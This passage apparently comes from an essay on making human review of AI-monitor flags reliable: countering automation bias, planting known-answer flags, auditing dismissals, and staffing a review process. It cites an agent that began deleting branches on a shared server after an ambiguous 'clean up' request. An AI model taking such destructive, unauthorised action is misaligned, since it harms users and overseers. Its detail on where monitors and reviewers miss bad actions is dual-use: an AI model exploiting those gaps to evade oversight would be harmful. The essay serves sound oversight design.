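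Such prompts can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three kinds of prompt did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

The estimation experiments described earlier suggest that committing to an answer can also make people too reluctant to change it. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the monitor's answer is slower, and it could make the final decisions worse if the monitor is more accurate than they are.

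A company could limit these drawbacks by asking reviewers for a first view only on severe flags and a random tenth of the others. It would then learn how often the monitor's verdict changes reviewers' minds. But reviewers would still know that the monitor had found something suspicious, because they would see only flagged cases. To get a truly independent view, the company would have to mix some unflagged actions into the queue.

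Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), receiving advice reduced the share of answers in which participants withheld judgment by 30 percentage points. Raising the stakes made no clear difference to this effect. The advice also lowered accuracy, by 17 points at low stakes and 11 at high stakes.

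Reviewers should have an "unsure" button before they see the verdict, and pressing it should send the case to a specialist. This will give specialists more cases, including some that the reviewers could have settled with a little more effort.

### Planting flags with known answers

Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tell screeners whether they caught them. An AI company can do the same by adding realistic, invented examples of bad behavior to the review queue. Software has to intercept the reviewer's response so that a planted flag doesn't pause real work.

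Suppose reviewers act on 30 of 40 planted true flags. Their estimated hit rate, *p*, is 75 percent. With *n* flags and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of plausible rates:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The range here is 60 to 86 percent. Reviewers with a 75 percent hit rate would catch about 68 of the 90 true flags in the earlier example, but the number could plausibly be as low as 54 or as high as 77.

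More planted flags would narrow the range. If reviewers caught 120 of 160, the range would be 68 to 81 percent. A single reviewer who caught three of four could have a true hit rate anywhere from 30 to 95 percent, so a few planted flags per person aren't enough to tell who is doing well. A team can pool its results to assess the whole group, but the formula will then understate the uncertainty if some reviewers are much better than others.

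A reviewer who acts on every flag has a perfect hit rate, so the company should also plant flags on harmless actions. If reviewers act on four of 40 such flags, they are interrupting about 10 percent of the harmless actions that reach them. In the example with 999 false flags, that would be about 100 needless interruptions.

Planting flags can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. Adding 40 true flags to the example's 1,089 would raise the share of true flags from 8.3 to 11.5 percent, and people may find problems more easily when problems are more common. To keep the share at 8.3 percent, the company would have to add about 11 harmless flags for each true one, for a total of about 480 planted flags.

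Reviewers may also start to assume that an alarming flag is only a test. For the most urgent alerts, announced drills may be safer than secret ones, although they are a worse measure of how attentive reviewers normally are.

### Auditing decisions and telling reviewers the results

Planted flags may be easier or harder to recognize than real ones, so the company should also have someone recheck a random sample of dismissed flags. The sample should include some accepted flags so that the person rechecking can't tell what the original decisions were.

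Even a large audit of unflagged actions can be falsely reassuring. If an auditor reads 3,000 of them and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad ones could still be as high as 0.1 percent. In the example, that would be about 99 of the roughly 99,000 unflagged actions, which is more bad actions than the monitor caught.

Auditors can find misses faster by reading more of the actions that scored just below the monitor's threshold, but they then have to give those actions less weight when they estimate the overall miss rate. They should still read some low-scoring actions at random, since a monitor's worst mistakes may be actions it scored as harmless.

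Reviewers should learn what the audits found, although feedback doesn't always correct misplaced trust. In two experiments, an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a drug. The doctors treating these patients could have spotted the error from the results of treatment, but they generally kept trusting the classification.

A direct warning may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. A company could tell reviewers which kinds of flag its monitor often gets wrong. The company should also judge reviewers' past decisions by what they could have known at the time, or they may learn to act on every flag to avoid blame.

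### A worked review process

Suppose a company's monitor checks 100,000 actions a week and raises 1,089 flags, of which 90 are true, as in the earlier example. The table gives one way to review them.

| Stage | What the company does | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| New flags | Runs them silently for a month, then sets an expiry date | Hospitals test alerts silently; expiry dates are extrapolated |
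| Ranking | Puts flags that prevent the most expected harm per minute first, plus a few at random | Extrapolated from the arithmetic of costs |
| Routing | Asks the user what they authorized and sends serious cases to an independent reviewer | Observational evidence from pharmacists; the split is extrapolated |
| Default | Holds the suspicious action and lets other work continue | Extrapolated |
| Hard blocks | Uses them for a few irreversible actions, with someone on duty to lift mistakes | A hospital trial tested a block; rapid release is extrapolated |
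| Evidence | Shows the request, command and affected files before the verdict | Tested on fact-checking, with a benefit that faded |
| Initial view | Asks for "act", "dismiss" or "unsure" on severe flags and a tenth of the rest | Experiments on deciding first gave mixed results; the "unsure" button is extrapolated |
| Reasons | Asks for a link to evidence, whether the reviewer acts or dismisses | Mixed hospital evidence; asking in both cases is extrapolated |
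| Checks | Plants ten true and ten harmless flags a week, and audits 50 dismissals | Researchers have planted cases among radiologists' work; use with AI flags is extrapolated |

Take the agent that began deleting branches from a shared server after a user asked it to "clean up old branches". The system holds the deletion and asks the user whether they meant the shared branches or only their own copies. The reviewer sees the request, the user's answer and a list of the branches, and records a view before seeing the monitor's reason for the flag. If the user meant only their own copies, the reviewer stops the deletion and links to the user's answer.

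If a review takes six minutes, the real and planted flags will take about 111 hours a week. Fifty audits at 15 minutes each add 12.5 hours, so the company needs about three full-time people. If it has only one reviewer, it should raise the threshold for minor flags or let software settle them, instead of cutting each review to two minutes.

After four weeks, the company can compare the results from 40 planted true flags with those from 200 audited dismissals. If reviewers catch 75 percent of the planted flags and do equally well on real ones, they will dismiss about 22 of the 90 true flags each week, among roughly 1,000 dismissals. The auditors should find four or five true flags in their sample. If they find 15, reviewers are probably dismissing about 75 true flags a week, and the planted flags were much too easy to catch.

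The company can also use planted flags to test the extrapolated parts of the process. For example, it could hide the monitor's verdict in a random half of cases and compare hit rates. It would need about 250 planted true flags in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 75 to 85 percent. At ten a week, that would take almost a year, so a small team should test the changes it expects to matter most.
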